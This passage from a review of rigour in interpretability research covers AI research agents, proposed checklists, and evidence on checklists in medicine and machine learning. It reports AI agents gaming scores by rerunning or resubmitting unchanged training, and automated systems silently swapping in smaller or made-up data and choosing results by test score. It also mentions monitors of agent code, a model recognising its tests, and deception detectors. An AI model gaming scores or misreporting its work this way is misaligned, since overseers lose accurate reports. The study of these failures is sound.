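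The agents did all the engineering without help. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced code that reproduced every result. Their conclusions were much worse than their engineering. In one project, the agent looked for a way to detect when a model that works on tables of data is receiving an unfamiliar kind of data. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and argued that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Generalising from a handful of chosen prompts is the same mistake, though here the examples were failures. In the other project, the agent studied personality traits that it had picked by hand, apparently because they were easy to tell apart.

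The agents had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections. One wrote that negative results on six hand-designed statistics did not establish the general claim. But the reviews listed such problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also ran follow-up experiments and extra checks, but neither started over with a different basic approach. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. They would need a good paper as a control.

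The study found no significant cheating. Its agents began with more appealing claims and abandoned them when the evidence contradicted them. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to cherry-pick results or search for statistically significant ones.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have encouraged the sweeping negative claim. Still, a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced many of the same problems.

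### Choices that the paper leaves out

Readers can miss a flaw if the paper doesn't mention the decision that caused it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for such decisions in two open-source systems that automate research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both systems are now old, and newer agents may behave differently.

The researchers invented a task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have seen it before. They asked each system to choose four of 20 datasets of varying difficulty. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82% of cases, regardless of the order. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across difficulty levels when it had no other information. When it could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest fifth.

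They also checked whether the systems would train on the test data. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that even someone who knew the hidden rule could score no more than 80% or 70%. A higher score would be a warning sign. Neither system had trained on the test data, but a few scores exceeded the limit because the systems had swapped the full dataset for a smaller sample or for data they had made up. Some of the resulting papers didn't disclose the swap.

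The researchers also tested how the systems decide which result to report. They took five candidate projects and reversed their test scores, so that the project that did best in training and validation had the worst test score. The systems tended to choose projects with high test scores even though their other results were poor. Test data are supposed to provide an independent final check, which they can't do if they are used to choose the result.

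Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for these flaws. Given only the papers, it was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. Given the code and run logs as well, it was right 74% of the time. Human-written papers can hide the same choices, but people seldom keep such a complete record of their discarded attempts.

### Where agents beat experienced researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. AI agents tried to train small language models to stop ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw the model's scores on several public benchmarks and tried again.

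The top-scoring method for each of the ten problems also reduced the behaviour on another benchmark the agents never saw. For seven of the problems, the researchers collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents in two ways. The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck inflates it. The human competition was also weak on three of the seven problems, where every human idea either failed to reduce the behaviour across all the benchmarks or damaged the model's general abilities. The result on the unseen benchmark is stronger evidence because it shows that the agents' success wasn't only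 due to luck on the original benchmarks.

The researchers also flagged 39 of these agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a better score, much as Epoch AI's models did. The researchers excluded all 39 attempts, and none of the methods they reported came from them.

### What separates the two groups of results

The agents that failed on open questions and the ones that succeeded on alignment failures both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so a stronger model doesn't explain the difference. A better explanation is that Chen and colleagues measured almost exactly what they wanted to claim, that a training method reduces a certain behaviour. This is a claim about effect, on the second rung of the ladder, so nobody had to decide why the method worked. The agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues went wrong in deciding what evidence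 would answer the question.

The successful project also took several decisions away from the agents. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any results and could not change the description afterwards. One monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that the code matched the description. Without such safeguards, a numerical target can make matters worse. In Epoch AI's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol reran training to raise its score, but on the open question about tables of data, it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. One model in two settings is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that agents try to get lucky scores when their goal is a high score.

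A clear target doesn't guarantee success either, because Epoch AI's agents had one and still fell far short. They were competing with a method that its inventors had tested and refined, not with first drafts like the agents in the alignment study.

Most claims about mechanisms in interpretability are hard to check automatically. Researchers can score an explanation automatically, but Heap and colleagues found that SAEs fitted to networks with random weights can score about as well as those fitted to trained networks. An agent told to maximise such a score could succeed without learning anything about the network.

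### A beginner with an AI assistant

These studies are only indirect evidence about whether an AI assistant makes a beginner's mistakes more or less likely, because the agents worked largely alone. They do suggest that an assistant would protect against some mistakes more than others. An assistant that can debug code and run experiments removes many of the errors that used to stop beginners early, so they start interpreting results sooner, with no more practice at it than before. Neel Nanda, writing about mentoring, lists interpreting results among the skills that take longest to learn, because feedback is slow.

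An assistant can also criticise a beginner's work, but the beginner would still have to recognise which of many comments was fatal. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers found the faults that mattered, but the agents failed to pick them out from the other comments. The agents also gave too much weight to their most lenient reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. A beginner hoping for good news could easily do the same.

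Carefully reading an AI assistant's write-up is not enough to catch these errors. Epoch AI's researchers found the repeated training runs by going through the models' work, and concluded that a human would need to check all of it. Beginners who can't yet judge a conclusion can still ask for the logs, the number of runs and the rule for choosing which to report. Those records would have exposed the reruns, but not the mistake of assuming that because six statistics failed, a seventh would too.

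## Checklists proposed for interpretability research

A checklist can make it routine to ask an AI assistant for its logs. Several groups have recently proposed checklists for interpretability research, some for authors and others for reviewers or regulators. They base their proposals on known mistakes, but none of their papers reports a trial of whether people who use the checklist make fewer of those mistakes.

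### Guidelines for auditing a study

Lan and colleagues want outsiders to be able to audit an interpretability study before, say, a hospital relies on it. Their tables pair common pitfalls with what an auditor should look for. Some entries are specific to a method:

| Method | Pitfall | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Taking a correlation for a cause | A follow-up intervention |
| Activation patching | Results that depend on how the researcher corrupted the prompts | Several sets of prompts, with the variation between them |
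| Sparse autoencoders | A latent that misses some cases because of absorption | A measure of recall, and an intervention to rule out absorption |
| Steering | An effect that fades on unfamiliar inputs | Tests on a range of benchmarks |

Other entries apply more widely. For example, the remedy for cherry-picking is to use random or complete slices of the data and to report negative cases. Lan and colleagues call these guidelines high-level and expect more detailed ones to follow. They note that existing teaching materials, such as Neel Nanda's advice and the ARENA course, don't cover the systematic auditing of finished studies.

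In an example audit, the auditors examine an invented study of a model that reads short patient descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. The study uses activation patching to identify the components responsible. The auditors check the task, code, prompts and baselines, reproduce the main plots, and find no problems until the eighth step, when they notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent".

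Suppose, for example, that the model gives "urgent" and "not urgent" a probability of 0.3 each before the patch and 0.45 each after it, with the rest going to other tokens. The probability of "urgent" has risen by half, but the logit difference between the two labels is zero both times, so the patch has not moved the model towards either answer. In the invented audit, the auditors reject the causal claim and ask for new experiments with a better metric.

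Lan and colleagues hope to see a public platform for developing better guidelines. A researcher could propose a guideline on its own page, and others would argue for or against it with links to experiments. Professional auditors could consult the arguments when choosing standards, and anyone could reopen the debate when new evidence appeared.

The platform would also collect small results that never become papers. For example, a LessWrong commenter retested the indirect-object circuit with a method called causal scrubbing and recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, but was unsure how to interpret the numbers. People who read only the original paper would not know about this result.

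Lan and colleagues also want a record of what each claim depends on, down to the individual plot or experiment. If an assumption proved false, people following the claims that depend on it would get a warning. For example, after Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact does not show where to edit it, such a record could have flagged every earlier study that used a successful edit to confirm where a model stores something.

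Software could also estimate how certain a claim is from how certain its supporting claims are. For example, if an argument needs three independent assumptions and each is 90% likely to be true, the probability that all three are true is about 73%. The inputs would often be guesses, and Lan and colleagues present such scores as suggestions for people to check.

Barez and colleagues also call for standardised evaluation, with a framework of five dimensions for judging mechanistic claims. Three members of Lan's team co-wrote the survey, so it isn't independent support.

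### Five disclosure rules

Lin and Liu, who audited causal claims in published papers, want major conferences to add five rules to their submission checklists:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. If it claims a cause, name the strategy that supports the claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, report a test that could refute it or an analysis of what happens if it is false. Failing that, state what finding would count against it.
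5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

They sketch how the rules would apply to the paper on the indirect-object circuit. Its abstract would state a causal claim that is supported by activation patching and assumes circuit completeness and pathway exclusivity. The main text would list three assumptions: the circuit includes every pathway that identifies the indirect object, patching does not activate parallel circuits, and the logit difference captures the behaviour. The researchers would test the first two.

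The sketch leaves out the fifth rule, which might have made the most difference. Wang and colleagues already had evidence against the first assumption, because their circuit failed the hardest completeness tests and backup heads took over when they ablated the name movers. Under the fifth rule, they would have had to state what they could still claim. Their paper already contains the evidence for one answer, that the 26 heads account for most of the model's performance on ordinary sentences but are not the only heads that can do the task.

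The third rule would not have helped a reviewer tell careful papers from careless ones among the ten that Lin and Liu first audited, because none had a dedicated section on assumptions. Checking for such a section would become informative only after many authors had started including one.

### What makes an item usable

Some proposed criteria are general virtues rather than specific things to check. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability. None meets all three standards, and five of the twelve ratings are "maybe". These ratings may be a fair summary of the field, but a reviewer can't learn from them what to look for in a particular paper. "Avoid cherry-picking" has the same problem, since few authors think their own examples are cherry-picked.

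A checklist item is easier to use if it requires something the author can produce and a reader can inspect. For example, "show 20 random samples" could replace "avoid cherry-picking". If a label fits only 80% of cases, there is about a 99% chance that at least one of the 20 samples will not fit, because $0.8^{20} \approx 0.01$. A reader could notice the mismatch without being an expert.

A small demonstration by Lan and colleagues shows the risk of checking research from its description alone. They had a language model compare a toy account of the indirect-object circuit with ten guidelines. The model marked eight as met, including "not cherry-picked", although it had seen only the written account. Another of the eight was for claiming that the circuit was minimal or sparse, which an author can meet without showing that the claim is true.

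Two readers should also give the same answer to a checklist item. The seven-item checklist by Joshi and colleagues shows that this can be difficult. Authors using it state what they measured, which level of Pearl's causal hierarchy their method reaches, and which level their claim requires. If the claim requires a higher level than the method reaches, they must add experiments or weaken the wording. They also list the alternatives they have not ruled out, what they varied to test robustness, and where the claim stops applying.

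The comparison of levels depends on how people read verbs. The checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association, but the same team's codebook for grading published claims puts "encodes" at the top level. A probing study that used the word would pass the checklist but fall two levels short of the codebook's standard.

The team used the codebook to grade 186 claims from 50 papers. This is a larger sample than in the audits described earlier, but language models did the grading. The main grader judged that 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than their methods support. Seven models then graded the same claims independently. They agreed fairly well on what the methods can show (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.66) and less well on how to interpret the wording of the claims (0.56, below the team's target of 0.6). Individual models judged between 34% and 66% of the claims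 to be worded too strongly.

Informal lists have similar trouble with wording. *Anti-Patterns & Common Mistakes*, an online guide to 15 mistakes and their fixes, suggests replacements for words that make components sound like people. It replaces "knows" with "increases logit for", which is clearer, but it replaces "thinks" with "activation represents", and "represents" is another top-level word in the codebook. One of its better items recommends checking that a model gets a task right at least 90% of the time before explaining how the model does it.

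van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) propose a narrower checklist in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that comes closer to what is needed. They studied the scores that language models give to explanations of SAE latents, changing one part of the scoring process at a time. For one score on Pythia-160M, the random draw of example texts accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE's architecture for less than 7%. A difference between two architectures measured on a single draw could therefore be mostly due to chance.

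The checklist has five entries: the text corpus, how the researchers sampled examples, the number of draws, the model that wrote the explanations, and at least one measure of stability. Each is something the experiments covered, and a reader can easily see whether a paper reports it.

van der Ben and colleagues also propose pass marks, which are less convincing. One is for the intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between latents:

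$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

The pass mark is 0.5. When only the random draw changed, none of the four scores tested reached it on either model, and the highest result was 0.35. A second pass mark requires the lists of top-scoring latents under two conditions to overlap at least twice as much as chance would predict. With 250 latents, two random top-ten lists share 0.4 latents on average, so lists could meet this standard while sharing fewer than one latent on average.

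One item in MechEvalAgent's checklist, from *The Story is Not the Science*, is clear but too weak, because it lets a single new example count as verification of a proposed concept.

A checklist can give an unreliable overall verdict even when each item is good. If two readers agree on each of ten items 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all ten for only about 35% of papers. Publishing the separate answers is therefore more informative than publishing a single pass or fail.

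### A list of ten items

The following list is new. It is based on the mistakes described in earlier sections and borrows from the proposals above. Nobody has tested it, and its numbers are only starting points.

| Item | Evidence to show | Mistake it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The strongest sentence in the abstract, next to the experiment that supports it and that experiment's rung on the ladder | Presenting a probe's accuracy as a mechanism |
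| Quantity | A formula for each quantity plotted, with the layer, token position and normalisation | Reading attention weight as information moved |
| Null control | Results of the same procedure on randomised networks or labels, with the reason for choosing that control | Crediting training with a result that a random network also gives |
| Baseline | Results of the simplest alternative, such as a word list or a random vector of equal length | Crediting a steering vector with an effect that any vector has |
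| Both directions | Raw outputs before and after inserting the activation, and before and after removing it | Overlooking backup components |
| Ordinary route | The effect of replacing the whole activation, next to the effect of replacing only the chosen direction | Patching through a route that the network does not normally use |
| Random cases | 20 random cases where the unit is active and 20 where the concept is present, all printed | Choosing examples that fit the label |
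| New source | Results on data from a source that played no part in forming the explanation | Naming a unit after a theme in one dataset |
| Rival explanation | Another explanation that fits the results, and the outcome of a test that separates the two | Treating one of several possible explanations as the only one |
| Log | How many units, prompts, settings and runs the researchers tried, and how they chose what to report | Reporting the luckiest of many runs |

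For each item, a reader would record "shown", "not shown" or "does not apply", with a page number. "Both directions" and "Ordinary route" apply only to claims about effects or mechanisms, and "Random cases" applies only when the author has labelled a unit. Using twenty randomised networks would take little compute for a probe but a lot for a study that has to train a new SAE on each one, so authors should report how many networks they used.

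Two readers should usually agree on whether the evidence is present, but judging whether it is convincing takes someone who knows the field. That knowledge matters most for "Null control" and "Rival explanation", because an author can choose an easy control or a weak rival explanation. The checklist also won't catch bugs or invented data.

### The list applied to the "uncertainty direction"

The fictitious beginner in the first section claimed that GPT-2 Small represents its own uncertainty along a single direction and uses it to decide when to hedge. The write-up passes "Quantity", because it states the layer, the token position and what the probe measured. It fails the other nine:

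| Item | What is missing | How to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Any experiment on how the model "decides" | Trace which heads and MLPs write to the direction and which read from it |
| Null control | Any randomised network | Train the same probe on 20 copies that keep the trained embeddings but have randomised layers |
| Baseline | A word list and random vectors | Classify the sentences by words such as "might", and steer with random vectors of the same length |
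| Both directions | A test of removing the direction | Remove it while the model continues new prompts, and count the hedging words |
| Ordinary route | A comparison with the whole activation | Swap the layer 6 activation for that of the matching flat sentence, first entirely and then only along the direction |
| Random cases | Anything besides five striking prompts | Print 20 random passages that score high on the direction and 20 random hedged sentences |
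| New source | Sentences the beginner did not write | Test the probe on news reports and forum posts that someone else has labelled |
| Rival explanation | A test of whether the direction only marks hedging words | Compare it with the spread of the model's output probabilities |
| Log | The number of layers, prompts and steering strengths tried | List them all, with the results |

The word list is a sensible first check because it takes minutes and could end the project. If it also classifies 95% of the sentences correctly, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that it detects anything more than words like "might".

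Testing the rival explanation requires texts whose wording doesn't match the model's uncertainty. Suppose that after "I'm not entirely", which hedges, the model gives "sure" a probability of 95% and ten other tokens 0.5% each. After "The winning lottery number is", which doesn't hedge, it might spread its probability evenly over 1,000 numbers. The model is confident in the first case, with an entropy of about 0.45 bits, and very uncertain in the second, with about 10 bits. If the first text scores high on the direction and the second scores low, the direction tracks the wording rather than the model's uncertainty, and its name is wrong.

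The beginner could also keep the experiments and claim less. "Hedged and flat sentences are linearly separable at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small" passes "Claim". Because the beginner would not be claiming an effect, labeling a unit or offering an explanation, "Both directions", "Ordinary route", "Random cases" and "Rival explanation" would no longer apply. The beginner could fix the remaining four failures without intervening on the network.

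### Objections

Lan and colleagues argue for drafting standards now, even though interpretability researchers still disagree about what the basic units of a network are. They say early drafts would reveal where people disagree, and that the field will be harder to organise once it has grown. Lin and Liu add that their rules don't impose any one theory of causation. Authors would only have to state assumptions that their experiments already rely on.

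These replies work well for items that require disclosure, but items that set a pass mark need more evidence. Van der Ben and colleagues took their scale for the intraclass correlation from a guide in the *Journal of Chiropractic Medicine*. They don't show which value predicts that a comparison between SAEs will hold up.

Other researchers would rather judge interpretability by whether it is useful. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends measuring progress on "proxy tasks", tasks on current models that stand in for a more important goal. In its main example, Anthropic researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, largely because the model recognised the tests. When they subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They had a very incomplete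 understanding of the model, but their vector, which came from a single pair of prompts, worked better than SAEs did.

Success on a task is good evidence that a method is useful but weak evidence about why it works. A paper that claims only usefulness therefore needs few of the ten items. For example, the method for making models forget dangerous knowledge worked, but not for the reason its developers gave. Whether a method succeeds also depends on how people define success. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector could excel on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception.

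Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task supports broader conclusions only if it rules out explanations that would work on the proxy and fail elsewhere. They and Google DeepMind both cite the disappointing performance of SAE-based probes on unfamiliar data. Google DeepMind takes this result to show the value of testing methods on tasks, while Joshi and colleagues take it to show that the training data did not determine which features should generalise. Joshi and colleagues say their theory makes such failures predictable, but testing had already revealed this one before they explained it.

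The two sides agree more in practice than this suggests. Google DeepMind also tells researchers to try simple methods first, compare new methods with baselines and test explanations with falsifiable predictions.

A completed checklist can also create false confidence. Lan and colleagues warn of "a false sense of rigor" and say that guidelines should not serve as definitive tests of correctness. In their medical example, the study would have passed a checklist that had no item on the choice of metric. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that conclusions about circuits flipped at a rate of 0.73 when the analysis changed in defensible ways. The choice of metric mattered most, but standardising it lowered the rate by only 0.14. Authors could therefore truthfully report using a standard metric even though their conclusion might still depend on other choices.

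Lin and Liu expect some authors to paste in boilerplate and want reviewers to learn to recognise it. Requiring artefacts such as 20 random samples helps, because these have to come from the study itself, whereas authors can reuse a standard paragraph on assumptions in any paper.

Standards might also discourage exploration. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wants the field to carry on in its "creative, chaotic way". The essay isn't about checklists, however, and it also calls for deeper theoretical work. Google DeepMind describes a project that began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?" and took a month or two of trying things before the team found a direction that seemed to correspond to the assistant's persona. A long list of requirements at the start might have ended that project.

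Researchers can avoid most of this problem by using the list when they make a claim and ignoring it while they explore. Google DeepMind similarly advises exploring freely for a period fixed in advance, then looking for a task that would validate the findings. Its team aims for two weeks but says the right length varies. The "Log" item still applies during exploration, because someone who kept no records can't reliably reconstruct how many things they tried.

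Checklist items can also stay in use after the evidence for them no longer holds, as the rule against interpreting single neurons did. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines for general techniques such as patching and steering should last, as good programming habits have outlasted particular tools. They add that a public page is quick to revise. But someone has to maintain the pages, and the platform has no users yet.

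An easier safeguard is to print, next to each item, the reason for it and the models the evidence came from. Readers could then see that the warning about attention plots is based on an equation, while the finding that random networks can score as well as trained ones comes mainly from SAEs on the Pythia models. Researchers should repeat the comparison of random and trained networks when they adopt new models or scores.

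## What happened when other fields adopted checklists

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of a checklist for interpretability research. The closest evidence comes from biology, medicine and other parts of machine learning, where journals, hospitals and conferences have used checklists for years.

A checklist might change whether a paper reports an item, whether the researchers carried out the practice, and whether the conclusion is true. People often confuse these three. Suppose a checklist requires authors to state whether a steering experiment included random vectors for comparison. An author who writes "we did not run this comparison" has reported the item without carrying out the practice. Another might run the comparison and forget to mention it. A third might run and report it but still wrongly conclude that the model relies on the steering direction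 in ordinary runs.

### Animal studies and clinical trials

The ARRIVE guidelines list what a paper on animal experiments should report, such as how the researchers housed the animals and whether they assigned them to groups at random. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) tested whether asking for a completed ARRIVE checklist leads to fuller reporting. They randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE into two groups. For one group, the journal told authors to complete the checklist and give the page where each item appeared. The other group went through the usual process. Trained assessors who didn't know which group a paper was in then scored the 672 accepted papers.

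No paper in either group reported everything on the 38-item list. That is a strict test, since a paper with a 90% chance of meeting each item independently would meet them all only about 2% of the time. But the typical paper fell far short of 90%, meeting 39.5% of the relevant items in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other. Only one item improved significantly. With the checklist, 74.1% of papers described the animals' living conditions, such as food and lighting, compared with 52.1% without it.

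The trial could have missed smaller benefits, because its planners chose the sample size to detect large changes in single items, such as a rise from 30% to 50%. In the checklist group, 41.5% of papers stated whether the animals were assigned at random, compared with 29.1% in the other group. Hair and colleagues did not test this difference. A simple test on their counts gives a p-value of about 0.001, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if they had planned the comparison. About 19% of papers in each group reported on blinding, which means keeping the people who assess the results from knowing which animals got the treatment.

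The Nature journals had more success. Since May 2013 they have required authors in the life sciences to complete a ten-item checklist while revising their papers. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared 443 papers from these journals, published before and after the change, with 436 papers on similar topics in other journals. The main measure was whether an animal study addressed randomisation, blinding, excluded animals and the choice of sample size. In the Nature journals, the number that addressed all four rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of 189 (16.4%). In the other journals, one paper did so before the change and one after.

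A paper could meet the standard by admitting that its authors had not taken a precaution. The published counts for the Nature journals show how often this happened:

| Precaution | Authors say they took it | Authors say they did not | No mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding, before | 4.0% | 1.5% | 94.4% |
| Blinding, after | 22.8% | 39.7% | 37.5% |
| Sample-size calculation, before | 2.0% | 1.5% | 96.4% |
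| Sample-size calculation, after | 14.8% | 49.5% | 35.7% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from authors disclosing what they had not done, which helps readers decide which results to give less weight. Even the increase in the first column may not reflect better experiments. Authors completed the checklist during revision, when most of the work was over, so some had probably already used blinding and only reported it then. The study was also observational, and editors may have started paying more attention to reporting at the same time.

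CONSORT is the best-known checklist for clinical trials. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, and five of those differences were statistically significant. For example, these reports were 1.81 times as likely to explain how the researchers hid upcoming group assignments from the people enrolling patients. If 30% of reports in other journals explained this, about 54% in endorsing journals would.

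None of these evaluations was a randomised trial, so journals that endorse CONSORT may have had better reporting anyway. "Endorsement" could also mean as little as a recommendation in the instructions to authors, and Turner and colleagues couldn't tell which journals checked that authors followed it. Three of the five reviewers had led the development of CONSORT.

An audit of the *Journal of Neurophysiology* is more relevant to conceptual mistakes, because it also looked at how authors interpreted their results. The journal's publisher had added reporting rules to its instructions in 2016 and 2018, after an earlier audit found poor practices. The later audit, *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite Journal awareness*, examined 580 papers from 2019 and 2020. It found that 40% did not define a threshold for statistical significance, and that 64% of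 the papers with p-values between 0.05 and 0.1 misinterpreted them. Several practices had not improved or had become worse.

### Surgery

Enthusiasm for checklists owes much to a study of surgery. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports what happened when eight hospitals in eight cities introduced a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO). Surgical teams used it to confirm that basic precautions had been taken and that everyone had the same information. The rate of complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the death rate from 1.5% to 0.8%. There were about 56 deaths among 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced, and about 32 among 3,955 patients afterwards. The study had no comparison hospitals, so other changes during the same months could have contributed to the improvement.

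The result was not repeated when hospitals across Ontario adopted checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after 101 hospitals introduced checklists, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

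One explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations, although those figures date from 2013, about three years after most hospitals adopted it. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health considered such figures implausible, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

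Another possible explanation is training. Urbach and colleagues note that the only other studies to find benefits as large as the WHO study's had included team training or a wider safety programme. But 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals also used an educational programme or another special measure, so if training explains the difference, the quality of the training must matter. Even intensive training has had mixed results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American project with team training, monitoring and coaching. In that project, infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but the death rate was 0.9% before and 1.0% after.

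Ontario's patients also started at lower risk, because about 61% of the operations did not involve a hospital stay. That left less room for improvement, but it can't explain the whole difference. Among patients who did stay in hospital, the death rate before the checklist was 1.71%, slightly higher than in the WHO study, and it fell only to 1.58%.

The Ontario study's 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, which excludes the near-halving in the WHO study but leaves room for a smaller benefit. Critics, including people who had worked on the WHO study and helped introduce the checklist across Canada, objected to the Ontario study's methods and conclusions in an article published by Longwoods. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* discusses the possibility that the original benefit came from a change in the hospitals'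 culture that accompanied the checklist. A government requirement might make hospitals use the checklist without changing their culture.

### Machine learning

In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist, a policy encouraging authors to share code, and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau et al., 2020) reports that the share of accepted papers with code rose from less than 50% the year before to 74.4%. The code policy is a more obvious cause of this rise than the checklist, which was introduced at the same time. Only 34% of reviewers said the checklist answers helped them evaluate a paper. Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of the research.

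Reviewers did check one of the authors' answers, which was whether the submission included code. Authors said it did for about 40% of submissions, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those. Some reviewers may have overlooked a link, but the gap is a reason for caution about studies that rely on what authors say about their own papers.

In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) had to rely on authors' own checklist answers, from 10,405 submissions to four conferences on natural language processing (NLP) in 2020 and 2021. To see whether reporting had improved, they compared accepted papers with 50 papers from 2018 that other researchers had checked by hand. Eight of ten items were more common after the checklist, but this compares authors' own answers with a stricter outside check. For example, 45.9% of submissions claimed to link to code. If authors overstated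 this as much as they seem to have done at NeurIPS, the true figure would be about 33%. Overstatement alone could then make a rate that stayed at 33% appear to rise to 46%.

Submissions with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, but those with "yes" to every item were accepted less often than the trend predicted. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors ticked every box to get through the form. The lower acceptance rate suggests that reviewers were judging the papers rather than the checklist answers. Rates of reporting barely changed from one conference to the next, so any initial improvement had probably levelled off.

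Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the answers to make authors more accountable. EMNLP, a large NLP conference, did this in 2025 with a newer checklist that also covers ethics. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 accepted papers. In the main track, authors had to give a reason for 2,074 of their "no" answers, and about 45% of those reasons were missing or no longer than ten words. A short reason can be a good one, so contradictions are a clearer sign of carelessness. In 281 of 1,809 checklists (15.5%), authors answered "no" to a general question, such as whether they had used or created any datasets or similar materials, and then "yes" to a question that only made sense if the first answer was "yes".

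Even a consistent "yes" could be misleading, because some authors who said they had discussed the risks of their work pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical details. Jinnath and Zhao also say that 53% of authors dismissed the risks of their work, but the answers show only that these authors did not claim to have discussed risks in the paper. Some may still have considered them. Without comparable figures from before the answers became public, nobody can tell whether publishing them made authors more careful.

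*REFORMS* (2023) is a checklist for other sciences that use machine learning. Its 32 items, grouped into eight modules and each with written guidance, come from a review of common errors and recommended practices. That is a sensible way to choose items, but the paper doesn't test whether using the checklist prevents those errors.

### What carries over to conceptual mistakes

The studies differ in which of the three outcomes they measured. For surgery, the last column shows the patient's outcome, because there is no research conclusion to check.

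| Study | Item reported | Practice carried out | Conclusion true, or patient better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and colleagues | Assessors read the papers | Not measured | Not measured |
| *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* | Assessors read the papers | Only as authors described it | Not measured |
| Turner and colleagues | Evaluators read the papers | Not measured | Not measured |
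| Pineau and colleagues | Authors' answers | Reviewers confirmed whether code was there | Not measured |
| Magnusson and colleagues | Authors' answers | Not measured | Not measured |
| Jinnath and Zhao | Authors' answers | Not measured | Not measured |
| Haynes and colleagues | Not applicable | Adherence, which was incomplete | Deaths and complications |
| Urbach and colleagues | Not applicable | Hospitals' own figures | Deaths and complications |

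None of the studies of research papers measured whether a checklist makes conclusions more likely to be true. Anyone who recommends a checklist for catching conceptual mistakes is therefore assuming that better reporting leads to better reasoning, or at least makes bad reasoning easier to spot.

Timing may be part of the problem. Surgical teams use their checklist while they can still change what happens to the patient. PLOS ONE and the NLP conferences asked for theirs at submission, and the Nature journals asked during revision. By then, authors can't blind an experiment that is already over. They can easily add a sentence about the animals' food, which may be why that item improved at PLOS ONE. Interpretability researchers can often rerun a model in minutes, so a late request for a random-vector comparison could still change the experiment as well as the write-up.

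Shorter checklists seem better, though the evidence is thin. Hair and colleagues recommend starting with a few important items, and the Nature checklist was much shorter than ARRIVE. But those two checklists also differed in timing and in how hard the journals pressed authors, so length may not explain their different results. Ontario's disappointing result also came from short checklists.

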